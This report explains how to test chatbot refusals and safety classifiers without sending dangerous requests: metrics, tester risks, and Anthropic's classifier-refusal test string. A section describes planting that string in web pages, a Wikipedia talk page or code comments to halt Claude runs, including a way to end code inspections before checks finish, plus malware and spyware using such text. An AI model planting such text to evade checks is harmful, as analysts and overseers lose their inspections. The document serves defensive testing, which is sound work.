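# Testing chatbot refusals and safety classifiers without sending dangerous requests

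## How chatbots decline requests and what a test can measure

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer most requests but decline some. The companies that run them want them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. In this report, a refusal is any response in which a chatbot system declines a request. Refusals have two main sources. The language model, which writes the answers, learns during training to decline some requests. A safety classifier, a separate program that reads the request or the answer, can block an exchange, send it to another model or flag it for later attention.

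Companies that build products on a chatbot, academics, government institutes, and users whose ordinary work keeps getting blocked all have reason to check that the chatbot declines the right requests. The most direct test is to send requests it should decline and count how many it answers, but the provider may flag or suspend the account, and each failure of the safeguard leaves the tester with harmful text. Several kinds of test avoid such requests. How much of the direct test they can replace depends on how a working system handles a request.

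### The path of a request

Suppose a graduate student attaches a paper about a bacterial toxin and asks a chatbot for a plain summary of how the toxin enters cells. Whether the chatbot answers can depend on the student's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice published ahead of the model GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same request to the same model and get different results.

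Classifiers then check the input. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that they check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. The attached paper could therefore trigger a block even if the question alone would not.

If nothing stops the request, the model writes an answer or declines in its own words. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains this behaviour separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same request. A model can also hedge and then help anyway. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models and found that nine of 18 leading models often did this on the riskiest prompts.

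A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and the chatbot usually shows them as they come, so a classifier has to judge an unfinished answer. Anthropic's original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the input and another for the output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input check with one that follows the whole exchange, because an answer can look harmless when read without its question. Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of computing, so they first screened exchanges with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. In a trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determined whether the system flagged them. The probe can be set to pass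 on anything doubtful, since a false alarm at that stage uses only some extra computing time and the user never notices it. Once the system flags an answer, it blocks everything after that point, so a student who asked for a summary may see it stop halfway.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. A fast classifier also screens all conversations and flags those about biology or cybersecurity for a slower reasoning model to examine. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, finds the same pattern of a low-compute screen followed by a stronger judge across the big developers.

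The last layer of safeguards acts on the user's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag some activity for human review, which can end in a ban. This can happen after the chatbot has answered, so an answer doesn't prove that every safeguard missed the request.

### Anthropic's refusals as a worked case

Developers reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes between refusals by the model, refusals by a classifier and inputs that fail a validation check. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a further possibility, rerouting.

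| What happened | What the developer's program receives |
|---|---|
| The model declined | Ordinary text, like any other answer |
| A classifier declined | A successful response (HTTP status 200) with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category; the text is missing or incomplete |
| A classifier declined and another model answered | Ordinary text, the name of the model that wrote it and a record of the switch |
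| The input failed a validation check | An error (HTTP status 400) |

A stop reason is the field that records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, distinguishes stop reasons from errors and counts a classifier refusal as a request that the service handled successfully. An earlier Anthropic guide put the model's own refusals under the same stop reason as classifier refusals. The current pages reserve that stop reason for classifiers, so a test script based on the earlier guide would miss all of the model's own refusals.

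Anthropic names five policy categories for classifier refusals. "Cyber" and "bio" cover cybersecurity and biology, and "general_harms" covers other areas of the usage policy. "Frontier_llm" is for requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and "reasoning_extraction" is for prompts that ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning. These last two protect the company's business more than the public, so a tester who counts every classifier refusal as a dangerous request will overcount. The category can also stay permanently empty when a refusal fits none of the five.

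Rerouting also complicates the count. API customers have to switch it on, and can either name up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose. In the consumer apps it is on by default, and a notice tells the user that the model has changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the classifiers' blocking on Fable 5 and 5.1 intentionally broad. Blocked biology requests may go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The substitute has its own safeguards and may also decline. Our student could well get a good summary of the toxin paper from a model other than the one selected.

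Once a conversation has switched to a substitute model, the API sends later turns directly to that model for about an hour. Those turns carry no switch marker, though each response still names the model that wrote it. If the first of twenty test prompts in one conversation triggers a switch, the other nineteen could therefore test the substitute instead of the intended model. Testers can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each prompt or by leaving rerouting off.

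### Why outsiders often cannot tell which layer acted

With Claude's API, a tester can usually tell from the response whether a request was refused. Other APIs require guesswork. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 returned error codes as well as written refusals, while GPT-4.1 returned only text, so the researchers had to search its answers for stock apologies. Some of those apologies were about the length of the submitted text, not its content.

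Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tried to infer from a refusal's form which layer produced it. They analysed 156,486 answers to requests for information about political figures and sorted the refusals into error messages, canned refusals (identical wording in reply to different prompts) and generated refusals (all others). They assumed that error messages and canned refusals came from an external filter and generated refusals from the model's training.

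A canned refusal may not come from a separate filter, since training alone can evidently produce fixed wording. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also had one dominant stock sentence each, and anyone can download those models and run them without a company's filter.

In a test by Weidener and colleagues, graders gave the same reason code to 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals. Rewording the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models tested. A filter outside the model would explain both findings, because it need not respond to instructions addressed to the model. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers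 did not observe such a filter directly.

Providers can see which layer blocked a request, and they sometimes tell testers. OpenAI told the outside specialists who attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards which stage had blocked them. It also runs many of its own safety evaluations on the model with the surrounding safeguards removed. Those evaluations measure one layer, whereas an outsider testing the ordinary product measures all the layers together, so the two results can differ widely and both be correct.

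### Counting right and wrong decisions

Whichever layer acts, a test has to compare what the system did with what it should have done. That gives four outcomes.

| | System declines | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | Correct refusal | Miss |
| **Safe request** | False refusal | Correct answer |

Each row has its own error rate:

- False refusal rate = safe requests declined ÷ all safe requests sent
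- Miss rate = dangerous requests answered ÷ all dangerous requests sent

Neither number means much alone. A system that declines everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero. Youden's J, a statistic borrowed from medical testing, puts the rows together:

J = share of risky prompts declined − share of safe prompts declined

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The general form of J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses that form to choose the cutoff at which a probe's score counts as a prediction that the model will refuse. In a test of the refusals themselves, sensitivity is the share of risky prompts declined and specificity is the share of safe prompts answered, which gives the formula above. If every risky prompt in the test really is dangerous, J also equals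 one minus the miss rate minus the false refusal rate.

For example, two systems might each receive 100 risky and 100 safe prompts. If the first declines 90 risky prompts and 5 safe ones, its J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the second declines 95 risky prompts and 90 safe ones, its J is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The second system catches five more risky prompts and would look far more cautious in a ranking by total refusals, 185 against 95, but it can barely tell risky prompts from safe ones.

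On the protein-design prompts, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 declined 95.3% of the riskiest tier and 91.5% of the benign tier, so its J, the difference between the two rates, was only 0.038. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, splits the same data differently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. With H and FA as the two rates, and z converting a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, it computes:

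- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first invented system has a d′ of about 2.93 and a c of about 0.18, and the second has a d′ of about 0.36 and a c of about −1.46. A strongly negative c means that a system tends to refuse whatever it receives. The paper's main finding is that changing the system prompt shifts this tendency more than it improves the system's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An operator who adds a stern safety instruction may therefore mostly get more refusals of both kinds of request.

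J also has a weakness, which is that it gives both error rates equal weight, however often each kind of request arrives. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra. The system declined 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should decline and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol declined 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra's J is clearly higher, at 0.782 compared with 0.652 for Sol. If one biology request in a thousand were dangerous, a rate chosen only for illustration, then out of 100,000 requests Astra would miss about 17 fewer dangerous ones than Sol and wrongly decline about 3,700 more benign ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed request can do, which can't be calculated from these four cells.

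Filling in the cells also requires deciding what counts as declining. SecureBio's test counts "soft" refusals, in which the system replies without giving a substantive answer, as declining. Hedged answers that still help are harder to classify, as are rerouted requests, which one model's classifier declines and another model answers. It seems best to count a rerouted request as answered by the system as a whole and to record the switch separately, since a weaker model's answer may carry less risk.

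### Three senses of "dangerous"

The table is usable only after someone has sorted the requests into safe and dangerous. People use "dangerous" to mean at least three things, and the differences matter for testing.

A request is usually dangerous because of the answer it could get. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer factual, historical or preventive questions about the same subjects. On this view, a request is dangerous if a full answer would help someone do serious harm, regardless of who sent it or why. A refusal stops the chatbot from giving that help, though other sources might.

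Some requests are illegal to send. The clearest example is a request containing child sexual abuse material, which is an offence to send even if the chatbot refuses. OpenAI (2025) reports attempts to upload such material and blocks attempts to generate it. A good research purpose does not by itself make sending it lawful, and laws vary between countries.

Other requests only make the sender look suspicious. A crime novelist might ask how long a poison takes to act, or someone shaken by the news might ask a string of questions about a mass shooting. Both could find the answers in an encyclopedia, but providers also look at patterns across messages and conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up signals of concern without fully capturing intent.

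In the two-by-two table, a request is dangerous if a full answer would help someone do serious harm or if the request is itself unlawful. A request that only looks bad belongs in the safe row, and declining it is a false refusal, though sending it may still cause the sender trouble.

In practice, prompts are seldom easy to sort. The riskiest prompts in the protein-design test asked for help designing proteins that bind to targets such as a toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents. Such a protein might be the start of a treatment, so answering is not obviously a miss. J is therefore better described as comparing "risky" prompts with safe ones. It measures how well a system's refusals follow the tester's own scale of risk, which can be wrong.

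### Four questions a test can ask

"Does the safeguard work?" bundles together questions that call for different evidence.

*Does the surrounding software handle a refusal?* A company that builds a product on a chatbot needs its software to detect when the chatbot declines. Anthropic's classifier refusals arrive as successful responses, so they won't trigger an alarm set up for errors. In batch jobs, where a developer submits many requests at once, a declined request is also labelled "succeeded". A program may also treat a partial answer as complete. Any refusal can be used to test for these problems, whatever caused it, so the table isn't relevant here.

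*Are safe requests declined?* The bottom row records this. The tester needs only safe requests to fill it in, preferably ones that a crude safeguard would mistake for dangerous ones.

To find out whether a chatbot answers dangerous requests, a tester has to fill in the top row, which covers the requests the tester would like to avoid sending.

Some tests measure whether a safeguard holds against someone determined to defeat it. A miss rate describes performance on a fixed list of requests, but an attacker can try again, change the wording and learn from each failure, and may need only one success. When OpenAI tests its models against this kind of attacker, it counts a run of attempts as a success for the defence only if every attempt fails. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the safeguard would block all 100 attempts in a run only about 37% of the time. Real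 attempts are not independent, because attackers build on what they have learned. Testers report these results in hours of effort and numbers of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report one serious weakness found in roughly 1,700 hours of red teaming, in which people with a legitimate purpose deliberately try to make a system do what its rules forbid.

A good result on one of these questions is little evidence of a good result on the others. A product can handle every refusal gracefully even though its chatbot declines the wrong requests, and a patient attacker may get past a system within a day even if it misses few requests on a fixed list. The following sections first cover what testers risk by sending sensitive requests at all, then take the four questions in order.

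## What a tester risks by sending sensitive requests

A tester who sends a chatbot sensitive requests can lose their account, and the requests leave a record that the provider may keep for years. In rare cases the provider tells the police. The chatbot may also answer more cautiously once the provider's systems have detected a worrying pattern, and the test results then no longer match what an ordinary user would get.

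### From a flag to a suspension

OpenAI looks for misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files. When one of these flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to detect any new ones, though the user can appeal.

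The rules prohibit attempts to circumvent the safeguards, as well as threats, weapons development and other obvious misuse. A tester who red-teams without permission can therefore break the rules even if the chatbot refuses every request.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced measures that stop short of a ban. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens in several chats. OpenAI said the changes would start to reach users within weeks. A tester who sends forty prompts about violence in an afternoon could easily seem to be fixating on it.

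Outsiders can't estimate how likely a suspension is. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't say how many chats were ended or how many accounts were paused or banned. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) found no commitment to include the number of bans.

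The October changes can also distort test results even if the account isn't suspended. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will become more conservative about information that could be misused. If a tester sends the riskiest prompts first, ChatGPT may then refuse some safe prompts that it would have answered on a fresh account, which would make the measured false refusal rate too high. Starting a new conversation for each prompt won't necessarily help, because the warning signs can come from earlier chats. A tester can check for this problem by sending the same few safe prompts at the start and end of the run and comparing the answers.

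A user's estimated age can have a similar effect. OpenAI uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and it is restricting practical information about weapons and security systems for users it judges to be under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. An adult misjudged as under 18 would see refusals that other adults don't. They can confirm their age through an outside verification company, which is worth doing before a test. If a tester is under 18, their parents may also learn of a ban, because since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

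### What the provider keeps

The conversation retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, and *Covered Models*, which covers its most capable models.

| Material | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| A conversation that the user deletes | Up to 30 days in back-end storage |
| Prompts and answers on the most capable models | At least 30 days by default |
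| Text of a conversation flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for a flagged conversation | Up to 7 years |
| Data attached to feedback, such as a thumbs-down | 5 years |
| Chats that the user lets Anthropic train on, with identifying details removed | Up to 5 years |

The two-year and seven-year periods apply when an automated system flags the conversation, even if nobody at Anthropic has confirmed the flag. The policy makes no exception for flagged conversations that the user later deletes, and Anthropic reserves a general right to keep material needed to combat violations. Deleting a flagged conversation may therefore remove it only from the visible history. Anthropic set the same two limits for its commercial products in a November 2025 version of its policy.

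The gap between the two periods could matter to a tester, because Anthropic may keep a score recording that a conversation looked like a violation for up to five years after deleting the conversation itself. During that time, nobody could reread the conversation to see that it was a test. Pressing thumbs-down to report a false refusal also carries a small risk, because Anthropic then stores the associated data for five years.

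Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. These agreements have become less dependable. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic launched both models in June 2026 with mandatory 30-day retention, overriding earlier agreements. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, so its systems need stored traffic to examine. Customers who bought access through AWS, Amazon's cloud business, were not exempt, since its documentation also made sharing data with Anthropic a condition of using either model.

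Anthropic has since eased the rule, though by less than the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* implies. Thirty-day retention remains the default, including for Claude Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November. Eligible business customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends this as a step toward a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping the customer's prompts and answers.

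None of these arrangements exempts a customer from the rules. Anthropic applies its usage policy, live classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, including traffic it doesn't store, and it may withdraw the zero-retention option in response to misuse. A tester with a zero-retention agreement leaves a smaller record but can still lose access.

Governments can also request data that a provider has stored. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. These figures don't show how often OpenAI complied, and they are very small compared with the number of people who use ChatGPT.

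### When a provider reports a user

The case that has most shaped OpenAI's policy on calling the police is a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees had reviewed the flagged messages.

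O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning, so the case did not meet the threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new ones. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts on those criteria several months earlier, so it had apparently begun to loosen them before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence, and get better at spotting banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.

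In an earlier statement quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, its policy was to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or time. A human reviewer is unlikely to see such a risk in a list of unrelated test questions, but might well see one in a long role-play in which the tester poses as someone planning an attack. Leaving out the details no longer rules out a report to the police.

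OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It did not break the figure down by country or outcome. It also gave no figures for earlier quarters, so it's impossible to tell whether the new criteria have raised the number.

One case that OpenAI cited shows how serious a referral can be. Rijo recounts a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The farmer was not testing the chatbot, but a tester could face a similar problem, because test prompts can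 look far worse without the replies or the plan that explains them.

A pending lawsuit could push companies to report more conversations to the police. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, alleging that the company had flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and chosen not to warn the police. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), and all the claims are untested. If the plaintiffs win, providers will take a greater risk by not reporting doubtful cases, which could include a tester's conversation.

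Providers report suspected child sexual abuse far more often than they refer users to the police over violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that collects them. That is about 700 a day, around 300 times the rate of its police referrals in the third quarter. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to make referrals over violence.

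On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced further measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, including interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, a person who seeks child sexual abuse material may get a warning, then a temporary suspension, and permanent removal after repeated violations. The warning concerns only the account, so a tester who gets one may still have made an illegal request, and OpenAI may still report it.

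### Charging for refusals

Anthropic now charges a small amount for some refused requests. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a request that a classifier declined before any output was free and did not count against the customer's rate limit (the cap on how much a customer can send in a given time), according to DEV Community's *Fable 5 refusals are 200 OK* (2026). Since September, all such refusals have counted against the limit, and Anthropic has charged for those in three of its five policy categories: biology, help with competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does not charge for refusals in the cybersecurity or general categories, or for those with no category. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and any text that had already appeared, whatever the category.

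The stated purpose of charging for refusals is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Refusals used to be free, so someone running an automated search for a weakness paid only for the attempts that got through. Now each refused request in a billed category costs as much as sending the same text in an ordinary request.

The charge for refused requests is small in most tests. At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand refused biology prompts of 400 tokens each cost $4. If each prompt includes a 20,000-token scientific paper, the total rises to about $200. If rerouting is on, the customer pays for both the refusal and the substitute model's answer. A determined attacker using short prompts could afford many failures at these prices, so the charge probably discourages careless bulk testing more than serious attacks.

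Anthropic says it chose the three categories because it measures low volumes of false positives in them, meaning requests that its classifiers wrongly decline. A low volume doesn't imply a low rate. Few people ask detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, so the classifiers could wrongly decline a large share of those questions and still produce few false positives. Anthropic warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the biology category. A biologist whose legitimate questions keep getting declined will now pay for each refusal.

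### Why a good purpose does not settle the matter

A provider may be unable to distinguish a test from an attack, because the tester and the attacker may send the same words and both may say they are only checking the safeguards. If providers accepted that explanation, attackers would give it too. Some of OpenAI's limits, including its new restrictions on details of past mass attacks, apply whatever the user's reason for asking.

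A provider cannot always be sure who is typing. When OpenAI first described its police referrals, Futurism asked how the company would handle people who impersonate someone and make threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. The same uncertainty affects research groups that share a login, because one member's prompts can put the whole group's account at risk.

Human review helps because a reviewer can see that forty prompts form an orderly series. But the reviewer has only the account's activity to go on, and Tumbler Ridge showed what can follow when reviewers decide that a disturbing conversation is not an immediate threat. A company that wrongly suspends a tester has to deal with an annoyed customer and an appeal, and providers would understandably rather make that mistake than miss a real threat.

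Researchers can lose access too if their behaviour looks dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had cut off a group of researchers whose behaviour had raised alarms, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. This is the company's account. In biology, the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a provider that sees only the conversation may have to act without knowing which is intended.

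A flag is weak evidence that anyone did wrong. Anthropic notes that harmless or beneficial work can trigger four of its five categories, all except requests for the model's reasoning. Dangerous requests are also rare enough that most flags may be false alarms. These are good reasons for careful review and quick appeals, but a tester who loses access will still be without it while an appeal is pending.

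Automated testing tools increase this risk. Petri, garak and promptfoo are open-source programs that can send a chatbot many hostile prompts with little human effort. They normally run on the user's own API account, so the provider sees a burst of suspicious traffic from one customer. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data to find this kind of pattern. All three tools let the user choose what to test, so before starting a run the user should read through the selected tests and remove any that send dangerous requests the provider hasn't agreed to.

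### Precautions

The most useful protection is written permission, which must come from the provider. A company that builds a product on a chatbot can invite someone to attack that product, but it can't waive the provider's rules for the underlying model. The permission should name the account, dates, subjects and kinds of prompt it covers. In 2024, researchers proposed that AI companies offer a general safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules. If a company has made no such promise, a letter permitting specific tests is the nearest substitute.

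Testers should use an account that the provider has approved for testing, separate from any account their other work depends on. A spare personal account still puts the main one at risk, because OpenAI may ban a violator's other accounts and has promised to get better at finding them. Using a spare account also makes an honest test look like evasion.

A dated protocol, written before the first prompt, gives a reviewer something other than the tester's word. It should record:

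- the question the test is meant to answer
- the full list of prompts, and which of them the tester expects the chatbot to decline
- who will send them, from which account and on which days
- who may read the answers, and what happens to any harmful text
- what would make the tester stop, such as a warning from the provider

During the test, the tester should save every prompt with its complete answer, the time and the request ID, a code that lets the provider find the exchange in its records. Anthropic asks for this ID when a customer contacts support about a prompt that is still declined after rewording. Complete records also guard against investigators seeing only one side of a conversation, which the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about. A protocol written after a suspension is much weaker evidence, because anyone could write one at that point.

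Testers can also send fewer sensitive requests. Some research questions can be answered without dangerous prompts, and tests that do need them can begin with a small batch to see how the provider responds.

Even if a provider agrees not to enforce its own rules, it can't make an unlawful request lawful. Nobody should send or ask for child sexual abuse material to see whether a chatbot refuses, even if the test protocol permits it.

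## Test strings that trigger a refusal on purpose

To check how a product handles refusals, a developer needs a way to trigger one on demand without sending anything dangerous. Makers of antivirus software solved a similar problem in the early 1990s.

### The antivirus precedent

People who had just installed a virus scanner wanted to see it catch something, and some asked vendors for real viruses. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, a page from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, compares this to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Most vendors had their own test files, but other vendors' scanners did not detect them. The institute then published a harmless alternative, the EICAR test file, which is 68 characters of plain text that antivirus vendors have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. It is also a working program for DOS, an old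 operating system, and only prints a message identifying itself.

AMTSO, a standards body for antivirus testing, explains in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) that the test file's designers wanted something a helpdesk worker could read out over the phone for a customer to type in. A company can also use the file to rehearse a virus incident, for example to check that the alert reaches the right administrator. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, wrote that scanning the file was one of the first things Virus Bulletin's lab did when it set up an antivirus product. Spam filters have an equivalent called GTUBE (Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email), which is also 68 characters long. Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* asks filter developers to add a rule that recognises this string in the body of a message.

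If a scanner detects the EICAR file, the user knows the scanner is running. AMTSO warns that this doesn't prove the scanner is properly configured, or even that it can detect any real viruses. Some people altered the file to test how well scanners detected variations, but an altered copy is harmless and no longer meets the test file's definition, so failing to detect it is not an error.

At first, any file that began with the 68 characters counted as the test file. Then someone wrote a worm that began with them, and many scanners reported it as the harmless test file. Some scanners also flagged documents that contained the string somewhere in the text. In 2003 EICAR and the vendors agreed that the string must come first, that only blank space may follow it, and that the whole file may not exceed 128 characters.

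### Anthropic's test string

An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation also gave developers a long fixed string that, when sent as a prompt, made Claude's API return the kind of refusal that a classifier produces. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that a refusal can arrive halfway through an answer, with no message for the user, and the product has to deal with the unfinished text and tidy up the conversation. The string let developers test this repeatedly without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

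After a classifier refusal, the developer's software has to remove or change the refused message before continuing the conversation, or the API will keep refusing. This step is easy to get wrong. Without it, a customer service bot that sends the whole conversation back to Claude at every turn could decline everything after one refusal, even a customer's "thank you". A single test with the string would reveal the problem.

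Anthropic also documented a second string, for testing how software handles "redacted thinking", the parts of Claude's reasoning that the API returns in unreadable form. In Frichette's limited tests, this string was much less reliable than the first. In a test for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, a programmer asked in a comment whether the string had broken on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the test on an older model. Supermodel Tools reproduces the code. Because the string was Anthropic's, the programmer couldn't easily tell whether it or the model's behaviour had changed.

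### How people misused the string

The refusal string also worked when it reached Claude inside other material, such as a web page, a support ticket or a shared chat. Anyone who could put text into Claude's input could therefore make it refuse.

The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a blog to try to reduce AI-generated spam. When a user asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. In Aphyr's tests, this happened only when the page marked the string as computer code rather than including it in an ordinary paragraph. The security researcher morattisec reported that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what it was seemed to stop the conversation.

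*The Refusal String Attack*, by clawtom, an AI agent that runs on Claude, describes how someone posted the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page with a remark about testing "the claude killswitch". The agent's scheduled session then failed every time it fetched the page, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs showed usage policy violations but no error message, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't help, probably because earlier runs had left the string in its saved context. The agent's operator eventually cleared that context and changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it.

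Those logs also matter for the risks to a tester's account. The agent had sent nothing dangerous, but its records showed violations because of text a stranger had posted.

In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik warns that the string could be used to avoid inspection. If a company has Claude check source code or design documents from outside, someone with something to hide could put the string in a comment or footer and end the run before any of the checks. The record might look as if the run had finished normally. Olejnik recommends marking such a document as "assessment incomplete" and checking it again by another route. Frichette cites malware that has used this technique.

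According to Frichette, the string had stopped working by May 2026. It is also missing from Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a later version of the documentation with examples for Claude Opus 4.7. As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation named no replacement and gave no reason for the removal. Anthropic's official worked example, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), shows developers how to detect a refusal and switch to another model, but its sample prompts are greetings such as "Hello, world", which shouldn't trigger the classifiers.

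People can also try to halt AI tools without the test string, by planting text meant to provoke a genuine refusal. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports spyware that carried such text.

### What a forced refusal can show

A forced refusal shows whether the surrounding software reacts properly. The product should detect the refusal, discard any partial answer, clear the refused message, give the user a sensible explanation and log what happened. It should do this everywhere it calls the model, including places developers easily overlook. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and "regenerate" features often build their own requests and can leave out the instruction to switch models after a refusal. Anthropic notes that the instruction also doesn't carry over to calls a tool makes while running. If the substitute model is overloaded,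 the API returns the original refusal, so a product that relies on switching must still handle a plain refusal.

The refusal doesn't show how a classifier judges real requests. Webroot compares the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't show how good the detector is. Anthropic's string contained no question about toxins or computer break-ins for a classifier to assess, so it would have produced the same refusal even if the classifier missed every dangerous request. A simple text match in front of the classifier could have produced the refusal, so the string did not even prove that the classifier was switched on.

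Test strings can help show which material a safeguard checks. EICAR, for example, supplies its file inside one and two layers of zip compression so that users can see how deeply a scanner checks archives. Aphyr's experiment was similar, but it does not show that Claude's classifiers ignored ordinary paragraphs, because the string may have needed a particular format that real dangerous text does not need.

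The string also simulated only classifier refusals. A product could pass the test and still treat the model's own "I can't help with that" as a finished answer, so developers have to test for that separately.

Researchers who measure refusals can use a forced refusal to check their scripts. If a script sends 500 safe prompts and records no refusals, either the chatbot answered them all or the script can't recognise a refusal. Researchers can tell which by sending a positive control, a prompt that any working safeguard should block. The string was an unusually safe positive control for classifier refusals on Claude, and researchers now need another one.

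### Safer designs

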